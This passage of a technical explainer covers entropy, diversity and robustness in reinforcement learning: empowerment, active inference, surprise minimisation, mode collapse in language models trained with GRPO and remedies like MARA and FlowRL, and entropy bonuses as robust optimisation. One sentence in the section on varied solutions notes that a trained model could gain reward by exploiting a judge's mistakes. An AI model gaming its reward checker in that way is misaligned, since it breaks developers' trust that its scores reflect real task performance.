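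Designers can also change this agent's behaviour by changing its body. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave the agent in the four rooms a small energy store, it ate often. With a large store it ate rarely, much as a MaxEnt agent rewarded for eating does when its temperature is high. They take this as evidence that goal-directed behaviour needs no reward function. It is equally evidence that choosing the energy costs, the food and the conditions for death serves much the same purpose as choosing a reward. This approach may still have an advantage, because a robot's battery and the ways it can break are often easier to specify than everything its owner wants.

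In *Maximum Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2024) make a more modest change and keep the reward. An agent with a body moves continuously, so each experience resembles the one before, and random motor commands may cancel out and leave the agent almost where it was. They therefore add a term to the reward for paths that spread through the states as widely as the agent's dynamics allow. They prove that the method generalises MaxEnt RL and allows an agent to learn within a single continuous attempt.

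### Noise, idle choices and empowerment

If an objective counts the environment's randomness, noise alone can supply entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this by making one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped to a random neighbouring square whatever it did. Increasing β drew the agent towards this room. Increasing γ drew it away, because an agent that looks further ahead accounts for not being able to get food there reliably. On the cart, an agent with β > 0 preferred the half of the track where its commands sometimes failed, which could shorten its life considerably.

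The same weight produced what they describe as a basic form of altruism. An agent shared a 5 × 5 arena with a pet that moved at random, and could open or close a fence that confined the pet. With β = 0 the fence was open about half the time, since operating it was just another action. With β = 1 it was open almost all the time, because a roaming pet made the next state less predictable. The agent would have done the same for a ball that rolled at random, so it was not acting on the pet's interests.

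Setting β = 0 removes the attraction to noise, but the objective then counts only the variety of actions, including actions that do nothing. The researchers partly avoided this in the four-room environment by removing moves into walls from the available actions.

Empowerment avoids both problems by measuring control. It is the most mutual information an agent can create between its next n actions and the state they lead to. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In a deterministic environment, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. The table compares the highest values available in one step, in nats, for three invented rooms. One has four doors to different places, another moves the agent to one of nine places at random, and the last has nine buttons with no effect.

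| Room | Action entropy (β = 0) | Action and outcome entropy (β = 1) | Entropy of the next place | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Random throw | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Nine idle buttons | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 | 0 |

Only empowerment ranks the doors above both of the other rooms. But an empowerment maximiser seeks places with many options and has no reason to use them. In the four rooms, an agent that looked five steps ahead alternated between the middle of a room and the food. In the cart-pole task, the agent held the pole near upright, where small pushes have large effects. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (2023) similarly found that empowerment maximisers favour such unstable balancing points and keep to a small set of states and actions.

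### The free energy principle

The free energy principle comes from neuroscience. It holds that organisms act to keep themselves in the states they expect to occupy, such as a normal body temperature, and so avoid surprise. Active inference is the theory of action built on this principle. Its agents minimise expected free energy, which in a fully observed environment adds up, for each step,

Σ p(s′|s, a) log [ p(s′|s, a) / q(s′) ]

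where the sum runs over the next states s′, and q is the distribution of states that the agent prefers. Each term is the KL divergence from the predicted next state to the preferred one.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this objective, like expected return, always has a deterministic optimal policy because the agent's score is an average over its actions. If the environment is deterministic, each action leads to a single state s′ and the score becomes −log q(s′). Minimising the discounted sum of these scores is the same as maximising return with log q(s′) as the reward. When q is uniform over the living states, the agent only tries to survive.

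An agent with uniform preferences doesn't spread its visits across states, because expected free energy compares each action's outcome with q separately. If two actions lead to two different states and q is uniform over them, each action has a divergence of log 2, and so does any mixture of the two. In one version of their objective, Hazan and colleagues instead compare the policy's overall distribution of visits with q, which gives a divergence of zero for the even mixture and log 2 for a fixed choice.

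In simulation, the agent in the four rooms settled at the food's location when given even the slightest extra preference for it. On the cart, its behaviour was also much less varied than the entropy maximiser's. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* also concludes that the optimum is deterministic, except when actions tie.

Active inference researchers accept part of this. *Reward Maximization Through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) sets out conditions under which active inference agents act as reward maximisers. But researchers developed the theory largely for environments in which some facts are hidden. There, expected free energy also favours actions that bring information, so the agent explores before it settles down. The simulations leave this out because their agents observe everything. Hidden facts would make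 an active inference agent curious, but only until it had nothing left to find out, and the objective would then give it no reason to vary its behaviour.

### Reducing surprise

An agent can also aim directly to avoid surprise. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) describes an existing method in which the agent keeps a running estimate p of how often each state has occurred in the current episode and receives a reward of log p(s) for reaching state s. The reward is −0.22 for a state that makes up 80% of its experience and −3.00 for one that makes up 5%. An agent seeking to visit states evenly would instead receive more reward for the rarer state.

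Reducing surprise works well as an objective in environments that become disordered on their own. In Tetris, falling blocks pile up into ever new arrangements, and the most predictable board is a nearly empty one, so an agent that reduces surprise learns to clear rows. In a quiet environment, the same objective gives the agent a reason to do nothing. Critics call this the dark-room problem, since a dark, silent room contains no surprises.

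Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, reply that an organism's expectations come from its whole way of life. An animal that expects to eat and move about would be surprised to sit in the dark without food. This removes the paradox by building preferences into the expectations, which then act as a reward. An agent that learns its expectations only from the current episode could still come to expect the dark room and stay there.

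### Choosing between more and less entropy

Agents that seek surprise may instead become stuck in front of a source of noise, such as a television showing random static. Hugessen and colleagues therefore built an agent that chooses whether to raise or lower surprise, depending on which it can control.

Before training, the program measures the entropy of the states that a randomly acting agent visits. At the start of each episode, the learning agent chooses to seek surprise or to avoid it, and it keeps that objective until the episode ends. The choice is then scored by

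|H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

and a standard method for balancing trial and error uses these scores to make later choices. If the random agent's entropy is 100, and the learner reaches 120 when it seeks surprise and 40 when it avoids it, the scores are 0.2 and 0.6. The agent will come to favour avoiding surprise.

The researchers trained each agent for 10 million steps, with five random seeds. In a maze, surprise-seeking agents found the goal, while surprise-avoiding agents stood still. In a large field of randomly moving butterflies, the avoiders caught butterflies because each catch left fewer things moving, while the seekers kept away. The adaptive agent learnt to explore the maze and to catch more than half of the butterflies without any reward for either. It also chose to avoid surprise in Tetris and consistently survived to the 200-step limit.

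Results on five simplified Atari games were mixed. The adaptive agent usually chose the direction in which it could change entropy more. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, its score rivalled that of an agent trained on the game's reward, and it also did well in Breakout. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, agents trained on the reward had about the same entropy as random ones, so controlling entropy gives an agent little help in learning to play these games.

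The butterfly experiments also show how easily the objective can stop matching the task. On a small grid, a random agent already catches most of the butterflies, so the learner changes entropy about as much by avoiding them as by catching them. The adaptive agent settled on avoiding them. When the researchers varied only the number of butterflies on the large grid, the agent caught almost all of them at the lowest density, avoided them at the highest densities and wavered in between.

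### When there is a job to do

None of these objectives refers to a task, so a designer who wants the agent to perform one must also include a reward for it. The designer can use entropy for exploration first and add the reward later, or combine the two from the start, as Bolland and colleagues do. Combining them generally lowers the return somewhat.

Under the maximum occupancy principle, one way to get an agent to do a task is to make its survival depend on the task. The can-collecting robot could burn one unit of energy per step and receive ten units for each can it delivers. To stay alive, it would have to deliver at least one can every ten steps on average. It would collect extra cans only as a reserve against running out of energy, and would spend the rest of its time wandering around the office. An owner who wanted more cans would have to give the robot less energy for each one.

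## Loss of diversity in language models trained with reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In MDP terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment adds no randomness. Path entropy is therefore the expected sum of the policy entropies at each token. Many prompts have several good responses, so these models are a practical test of the objection that reward maximisation gives variety no value of its own.

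### Training on checkable answers

Developers teach models to reason by giving them problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. In the simplest version, a correct response earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns 0. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats three steps:

1. Sample a group of responses to the same prompt, often eight, and score them.
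2. Compute each response's advantage, A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
3. Make the tokens in responses with positive advantages more likely and those in responses with negative advantages less likely. To keep the step small, ignore any further gain once a token's probability has changed by about 20%.

If two of eight responses are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. These advantages are the same whether the two correct responses use different methods or are almost identical. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Some versions also subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the trained model to the reference model, which is the model before reinforcement learning.

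### The fall in entropy

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked the average policy entropy per token while training 11 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. Entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

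Accuracy R and entropy H closely followed a curve with two fitted constants:

R = −a exp(H) + b

With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy is 30% when entropy is 0.69 nats, 48% when it is 0.1 and 50% when it reaches zero, where the curve has its maximum of b − a. For one family of models, Cui and colleagues fitted the constants to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three different algorithms produced the same curve for the same model and data. Cui and colleagues caution that the law may not be universal, because researchers who used other models or data generated by other policies saw different patterns.

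The curve describes training without intervention. It doesn't show that models must lose entropy to become more accurate, since both changes could result from models settling on answers that earn reward. Cui and colleagues later trained models that kept much more entropy and outperformed the ordinary ones.

They also derived an approximate rule for when entropy falls. For an idealised policy with a separate adjustable score for each action, and one common type of update,

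change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(log π(a|s), A(s, a))

where η is the step size and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when likely actions tend to have high advantages. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. If the likely answer is correct, training makes the model more certain and entropy falls. If the unlikely answer is correct, entropy rises until the two are equally likely, and only then falls. In the experiments the covariance stayed mostly positive, because the tokens that the model already favoured tended to be the ones that earned reward.

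### One attempt and many attempts

Researchers often report both pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that training on checkable answers frequently lowers pass@k while raising pass@1, which they describe as a central paradox.

Suppose, for example, that one method solves 60% of problems, another solves the remaining 40%, and the model cannot tell in advance which method a problem needs. Before training, it chooses the first method 60% of the time. Its single-attempt accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds on 99.8% of problems. If training makes the model always use the first method, its single-attempt accuracy rises to 60%, but ten attempts then also solve only 60% of problems.

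The second policy is optimal under the objective, which rewards each response separately rather than rewarding the best of ten. The loss of diversity matters when a checker can pick out the successful attempt from several. It also matters during training, because a model can learn a rare method only from responses that use it. The same would apply to a model that kept learning after deployment.

### What the KL penalty preserves

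The example assumed that one method was better on average. Training can also remove variety among equally good answers, and part of the reason lies in the KL penalty. As with the penalties for leaving a reference policy described earlier, the optimum has an exponential form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)

Here y is a whole response. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, rewrite this as a comparison of two responses:

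log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β

If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero, and the responses keep the relative probabilities they had before training. Suppose the reference model gives probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 to a question's two correct answers, A and B, and 0.90 to a wrong answer. The table shows the optimal policies under a KL penalty and under an entropy bonus with no reference model.

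| Objective | A | B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Reward with KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.209 | 0.023 | 0.768 |
| Reward with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.0004 |
| Reward with entropy bonus, α = 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.00002 |

Under the KL penalty, A stays nine times as likely as B whatever the value of β. The entropy bonus makes them equally likely because it does not depend on the reference model.

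A pure entropy bonus is still hard to use on whole responses, because there are far more ways to write a wrong answer than a right one. If the question had a million wrong answers instead of one, the optimal policy would be wrong 96% of the time at α = 0.1, but only 0.1% of the time at α = 0.05. The reference model protects against this problem by giving nonsense a very low probability from the start.

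When rewards differ even slightly, a weak KL penalty leaves almost no variety. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference model but differ in reward by 0.1. With a penalty weight of β = 0.001, a common setting, the better response becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. An entropy bonus of the same weight has the same effect. The worse response keeps some probability, but at around 10⁻⁴³ it will almost never be sampled. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states that KL and entropy penalties prevent mode collapse, which is true only in the narrow sense that they leave every action with some probability if the reference model does.

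Another common explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. Supposedly, minimising the reverse KL, KL(π‖p), makes a policy settle on one peak of a target p, while minimising the forward KL, KL(p‖π), makes it cover all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this holds only when the policy cannot represent the whole target, as with the single bell curve in soft actor-critic. A language model can represent many peaks, so both directions have the same minimum. They also show that reversing the KL penalty itself does not change the 9:1 ratio.

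In one experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which was more likely under the original model. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective explains why 2 did not become as likely as 1. But that optimum would never make the less likely number the more likely one, so the training process must also have contributed to the runs that ended up producing only 2.

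### Drift between equally good answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study that process. They imagine a policy that chooses directly among outcomes, has a separate score for each, and follows the gradient of expected reward in tiny steps. The relative probability of outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

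where Aᵢ is the reward of outcome i minus the policy's average reward. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the likelier one grows faster because the policy samples it more often. It then has an even higher probability, which widens the gap further. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under expected return, even when rewards are equal and whatever the algorithm, entropy bonus or KL penalty.

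The equation is correct, but the conclusion is too broad. If every outcome with positive probability has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. The same is true of GRPO, where every response in the group has an advantage of zero. Probability drifts between equally good answers only if worse answers still have some probability. If w is the total probability of wrong answers, and two correct answers each earn 1, both correct answers have an advantage of w and the rate is w(p₁ − p₂).

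For the question with answers A and B, solving the equation gives the following path, with all wrong answers treated as one outcome.

| Probability of being wrong | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 50% | 25 to 1 |
| 10% | 73 to 1 |
| 1% | 240 to 1 |

Most of the variety among correct answers disappears while the model is still learning to be correct. The drift then slows, and each further tenfold increase in the ratio takes about a hundred times as long. With large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast the model moves along this path but not the path itself. Real language models share parameters across prompts and responses, so the numbers are only illustrative.

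The drift also depends on the algorithm. Under the natural policy gradient, another standard update rule, an action's score changes in proportion to its advantage rather than to its probability times its advantage. Two equally good answers then keep the same probability ratio, even though the objective is unchanged. This is consistent with the earlier result that expected return does not depend on how probability is divided among tied answers, so the objective permits the collapse that the usual gradient causes.

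An entropy bonus changes the end result by making equally good answers equally likely. A KL penalty instead restores the ratio their probabilities had in the reference model. Sinha and colleagues add that their equation holds only while the objective is expected return, and a bonus or penalty changes that objective. Their practical warning then applies less strongly, but it does apply, because a small bonus still lets answers with slightly different rewards have very different probabilities.

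The kind of entropy also matters. In one of their grid experiments, two end points had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to the first and only 7 to the second. GRPO with an entropy bonus reached the first almost every time. Even if training worked perfectly, a bonus for varied paths would favour an even spread over the 42 successful paths, so the policy would reach the first end point five times as often as the second. The observed collapse was more extreme than that, so the choice of entropy explains only part of it.

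### Changing the rewards

If the optimum gives too little probability to a rare correct answer, the designer can raise that answer's reward. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate how much is needed and call the method mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). Within each batch, the algorithm:

1. selects the responses whose reward is at least some threshold;
2. chooses as the anchor z the selected response that is most likely under the reference model;
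3. gives every selected response y the reward R(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)), and leaves the other rewards alone.

In the example with β = 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 log 9 = 1.22. The optimal policy then gives each a probability of almost exactly one half. Because MARA treats any response that meets the threshold as good enough, it can also equalise the probabilities of responses whose original rewards differ slightly, which an entropy bonus cannot do.

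On the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers almost equally often and were still correct. On creative questions, a reward model not used in training gave MARA's responses a score of 1.45 or 1.60, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. MARA also produced 4.1 or 4.6 functionally distinct responses, compared with 4.0 for GRPO. In a drug-discovery test, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules and the standard method found 6,569, but MARA's molecules did not cover more structural families. These gains are modest, and the evidence is clearest on the simplest task.

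Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often its outcome occurs, which they call inverse probability scaling. The algorithm estimates this frequency from the outcome's share of the sampled group, then runs GRPO as usual with the scaled rewards. A minimum share prevents very rare outcomes from receiving enormous rewards.

Suppose ten responses contain A six times, B twice and wrong answers twice. The scaled rewards are 1/0.6 = 1.67 for A and 1/0.2 = 5 for B. The group's average is 2, so A now has a negative advantage although it is correct, and the update shifts probability towards B. In the idealised model, the only resting point is

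pᵢ = rᵢ / Σₖ rₖ

and Sinha and colleagues prove that the policy converges to it. Equally good answers become equally likely, and answers with no reward disappear.

Making probability proportional to reward can work badly when poor answers receive some reward. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and a hundred others have a reward of 0.1 each, the policy chooses a poor one 91% of the time. The method therefore suits tasks in which unacceptable outcomes receive no reward.

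In HypoSpace, a benchmark of this kind, each problem has a finite list of valid hypotheses, such as all the cause-and-effect diagrams that fit a set of observations. Sinha and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model and measured the share of valid hypotheses it found over many samples.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
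| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

FlowRL is a competing method. The differences are large, and the benchmark directly measures how varied the solutions are. The 43.9% is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and minimum share, but even the worst reached 17.6%.

The molecular results deserve less weight. On one task, inverse probability scaling found 1,478 qualifying molecules within 5,000 evaluations, while the standard method found about one. But on a task with the same name and threshold, GX-Chen and colleagues found 100 molecules with the standard method in only about 1,430 evaluations. The baseline in the later comparison was therefore probably much weaker.

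### Matching a distribution

FlowRL aims at a target distribution instead of a maximum. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapt it from generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects in proportion to their rewards. The target for a prompt is

π_ref(y) exp(c r(y)) / Z

where c is the weight on reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z by listing every possible response, so a small neural network learns to estimate it. For a response of n tokens, the loss is

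w [ log Z + (1/n) log π(y) − c r̂(y) − (1/n) log π_ref(y) ]²

Here r̂ is the reward after GRPO's standardisation, and w corrects for responses that an older version of the model wrote. Dividing by n keeps long responses from producing unstable updates. The researchers set c to 15.

Apart from these adjustments, the target is the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1/c, so two correct answers of equal length keep their 9:1 ratio. The ratio can grow under GRPO. FlowRL can prevent this, but it isn't designed to make rare answers as likely as common ones.

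On six maths benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% after training with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. Zhu and colleagues also asked a language model to judge whether 16 responses to each competition problem used different strategies, not just different wording. The diversity score was 2.28 for FlowRL, 1.31 for PPO and 1.23 for GRPO.

Sinha and colleagues found less benefit from FlowRL. On a grid with several equally rewarding peaks, they report that it concentrated on one peak, as GRPO did, although both had an entropy bonus. Inverse probability scaling found all the peaks. FlowRL's target should treat equal peaks alike unless the reference policy favours one, so the training, not the target, probably caused the failure.

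The strength of the baselines is also uncertain. On the 2024 questions of AIME, a US mathematics competition, Zhu and colleagues report scores of 13.5% for GRPO and 15.4% for FlowRL, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model. Cui and colleagues obtained 21.2% with GRPO from the same model and a similar set-up. FlowRL's lead may therefore depend on how well each team ran GRPO.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, compare responses only within the sampled group. Their method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), has four steps:

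1. Give each response in the group a target share proportional to exp(r/α).
2. Compute the model's current shares from the average log-probability per token of each response.
3. Take the average squared difference between the two sets of shares.
4. Multiply this by a weight and add it to the usual GRPO loss.

For a group with two correct and two wrong responses and α = 1, the targets are 0.37 for each correct response and 0.13 for each wrong one. Unlike the KL-penalised optimum, these targets are the same for equally good responses, regardless of their probability under the reference model. But they cover only the responses just sampled, so if seven of eight use one method, that method receives most of the target. Matching the per-token average also doesn't make whole responses of different lengths equally likely.

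The DMPO paper describes its method as an approximation to minimising the forward KL divergence, and attributes GRPO's collapse to the reverse KL divergence. It argues that GRPO is the limit of an entropy-regularised objective as the temperature falls to zero, where the target distribution puts all its probability on a single best response. But if several responses tie for best, the target in that limit divides the probability evenly among them. The argument therefore explains why a policy would collapse onto a slightly better response, but not why it would collapse onto one of several equally good responses.

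The main tests of DMPO used hard optimisation puzzles, such as finding a short tour through a set of cities. The quality score compares each solution with one from a conventional solver, and invalid solutions score zero. DMPO scored 43.9% on text puzzles and 43.1% on puzzles with images, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. On maths benchmarks, DMPO averaged 44.5%, GRPO 42.5% and FlowRL 40.2%, whereas FlowRL scored higher than GRPO in the FlowRL paper's own tests.

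A more direct response to falling pass@k is to reward a whole group of attempts if any of them succeeds. In the same image-based tests, the better of two such methods produced valid solutions 62.7% of the time, compared with 55.7% for GRPO, but its valid solutions were no better, and its quality score was only 34.8%.

The puzzle scores show that DMPO finds better solutions, which fits the idea that it explores for longer, but they do not measure how many different solutions it finds. The matching term alone scored 38.5%, about the same as GRPO, so the improvement came from combining the two.

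### Entropy bonuses on tokens

The simplest remedy adds an entropy bonus at every token. Most implementations reward only the randomness of the current choice and leave out the future entropy that the soft Bellman equation includes. The AI company Skywork reported gains from the bonus, but Cui and colleagues found no setting that helped. Bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 made little difference, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy. A KL penalty also stabilised entropy, but it reduced accuracy.

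The sensitivity is unsurprising because a model chooses each token from a large vocabulary, and at most points in a calculation only a few choices make sense. A response may run to thousands of tokens, so even a small chance of a nonsensical token at each step can ruin the whole response.

*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports high entropy at words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", and at points where a model checks or corrects its work. Its method adds a capped entropy term to the advantage, so that training gives more weight to choices made at uncertain points. The algorithm treats this term as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, so the term does not directly increase entropy.

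Cui and colleagues limit updates on the tokens that reduce entropy most, which are those with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage. In one of their models, this covariance averaged 0.003 across all tokens but 5.7 for the top 0.02%. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov penalises changes in the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. Each method affects at most 0.2% of tokens.

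| Average score on seven maths benchmarks | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Once entropy had levelled off under GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. The larger model's improvement shows that the ceiling in the fitted law is not a fixed limit of the model and its data. However, Cui and colleagues saw no consistent relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's performance, and they left open whether an ideal level exists. They measured accuracy, not the number of distinct solutions.

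Low entropy may still be a warning sign. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models whose entropy collapses more severely are also more poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence is a worse guide to whether they are right. This correlation does not establish that raising entropy would fix the calibration.

### Varied wording and varied solutions

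Suppose one model always solves a problem by algebra but makes ten independent choices between two equally likely synonyms. It can write 1,024 different texts, so its path entropy is 10 bits. A second model uses algebra or geometry with equal probability and always writes the same text for each method, so its path entropy is 1 bit. A token-level entropy bonus would be larger for the first model, even though only the second has more than one way to solve the problem.

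In the creative-question test by GX-Chen and colleagues, GRPO raised a measure of varied phrasing from 0.41 to 0.50 but lowered a measure of varied meaning from 0.22 to 0.19. MARA raised the phrasing measure further but scored no higher than GRPO on meaning. MARA's target gives each good text equal probability, so a solution that can be worded in many ways still receives more total probability than one that can be worded in only a few.

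DMPO had lower token entropy than GRPO during training but found better solutions to the puzzles. Li, Li and colleagues interpret GRPO's higher entropy as confusion, because its responses had shrunk to fewer than 200 tokens while DMPO's stayed at about 400. The measurements don't establish that GRPO was confused, but the result shows that entropy alone is not enough to decide which model explores more usefully.

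Rewarding varied solutions requires a rule for when two responses count as the same. HypoSpace has one because a program can compare two diagrams or logical expressions. For a maths problem with a single numerical answer, inverse probability scaling based on the final answer would treat every correct response as the same outcome, so a rare geometric solution would get no more reward than a common algebraic one. Distinguishing responses by method would require a judge that can recognise different methods, such as the language model that scored FlowRL's responses, and the trained model could then gain reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

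## Protection against changed rewards and dynamics

An agent that knows several ways to do a task may still succeed when one of them stops working. Variety could therefore help an agent cope with change, which would connect the two objections to reward maximisation. The main mathematical argument for this benefit comes from robust reinforcement learning, which optimises an agent's performance in the worst of a range of environments.

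### Planning for the worst case

A robust objective replaces the single environment with a robust set, a collection of altered rewards r̃ and altered dynamics p̃ around the original r and p. The agent looks for the policy whose worst result over the set is best:

maximise over π:  min over (p̃, r̃) in the set of J(π; p̃, r̃)

Researchers often describe the minimum as the choice of an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the environment where that policy performs worst.

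Suppose the owner of the can-collecting robot knows only that the chance of avoiding a breakdown when searching on a low battery is somewhere between 60% and 90%. Starting from a high battery, a robot that always searches has an expected return of 16.5 if the chance is 90% and 10.1 if it is 60%. A robot that recharges when low gets 13.8 in either case, so the robust objective favours recharging. If the chance turns out to be 90%, the owner loses 2.7 in expected return by recharging.

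This robust policy is deterministic, so preparing for change does not always require randomness. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) note in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that a deterministic policy is enough when the adversary can alter each action separately. Randomness can help when changes to different actions are linked. Suppose two actions each give a reward of 1, and the adversary can remove the reward from only one of them. Choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an expected reward of ½, whereas a fixed choice could leave the agent with nothing, as in the earlier example of the two patients who needed the same dose of medicine.

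### The entropy bonus as a worst-case reward problem

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) showed in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that an entropy bonus implicitly defines a robust set of this linked kind. If rewards are finite and the policy gives every action some probability, the entropy objective equals the policy's worst-case return over that set of altered rewards, apart from a constant.

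Their example is a single choice between two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. With α = 1, take the set of all altered rewards that satisfy

exp(2 − r̃₁) + exp(1 − r̃₂) ≤ 2

The original rewards are in the set because they make each term equal to 1. The adversary can lower one reward only by raising the other, and neither can fall by more than log 2 ≈ 0.69.

If the agent takes the two actions with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the adversary does the most damage by setting

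r̃ᵢ = rᵢ − log(2pᵢ)

which lowers the reward for any action that the agent takes more than half the time. Averaging these rewards gives the guarantee:

worst-case reward = expected original reward + policy entropy − log 2

| Policy | Expected original reward | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better action | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Better action 73% of the time | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Even split | 1.50 | 1.50 |

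The middle row is the optimal policy under the entropy bonus. It earns 0.27 less than always taking the better action under the original rewards, but 0.31 more in the worst case. If the agent always takes the better action, the adversary pushes that action's reward down towards 1.31 and makes the other action's reward enormous, which doesn't help the agent because it never takes that other action. The worst-case rewards for the entropy-optimal policy are 1.62 for both actions, so the agent would gain nothing by changing its probabilities. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues prove in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) that this indifference also holds in problems with many steps.

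The set is an unusual model of what might go wrong, because it excludes a simple cut to the first reward that leaves the second unchanged. A designer can enlarge the set by giving the adversary a budget ε, which raises the limit from 2 to 2 exp(ε). This lowers every policy's guarantee by ε, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

When an episode has several steps, the limit applies to an average over the states that the policy visits. The adversary can therefore concentrate its changes in a few important states, and the robust set depends on the policy.

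### Why the constant matters

Eysenbach and Levine state the equality without the constant. For the two actions, this version is exact only if the limit in the set is 1 instead of 2. With that limit, each term must be below 1, so every altered reward is higher than the original, and the guarantee rises to 2.31, more than the original reward for either action. Brekelmans and colleagues object that such a policy is robust only to increases in reward.

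They measure the policy's KL divergence from a uniform policy instead of its entropy. If every state has the same number of actions, this only supplies the missing constant. For a general reference policy π₀ and temperature α, the condition in each state becomes

Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp((r(s, a) − r̃(s, a))/α) ≤ 1

The constant also determines whether a higher temperature makes a policy more robust. Eysenbach and Levine used the limit of 1 and were surprised to find that raising the temperature shrank the set. Raising it enlarges the set when the constant is included, as the two-action example shows.

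| α | Largest possible cut to one reward | Guarantee of the entropy-optimal policy | Guarantee of always taking the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 6.93 | 1.51 | −4.93 |

At a low temperature, the entropy bonus protects only against tiny changes, and a deterministic policy does almost as well. A high temperature protects against large changes, but it makes the agent choose actions almost at random.

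When the reference policy is non-uniform, the adversary can cut the rewards of rare actions more than those of common ones. It can lower the reward of an action that the reference takes 90% of the time by at most 0.11α, compared with 2.3α for an action taken 10% of the time. A KL penalty with such a reference therefore gives little protection against a large drop in the reward of the reference's most common action.

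### Changed dynamics

The result for dynamics is weaker. Eysenbach and Levine assume positive rewards, episodes of T steps without discounting, and dynamics with finite entropy. The agent must also train on a different, pessimistic reward:

r̄ = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′|s, a)

where the second term is the entropy of the next state. Let J̄ be the entropy objective with this reward and α = 1. For every altered environment in a certain set,

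expected original return ≥ T exp(J̄ − ε)

The size ε of the set limits how unlikely the altered dynamics may make transitions that the original dynamics made likely.

The proof has three steps:

1. Write the return under the altered dynamics as an average over paths in the original environment, weighting each path by how much its probability has changed.
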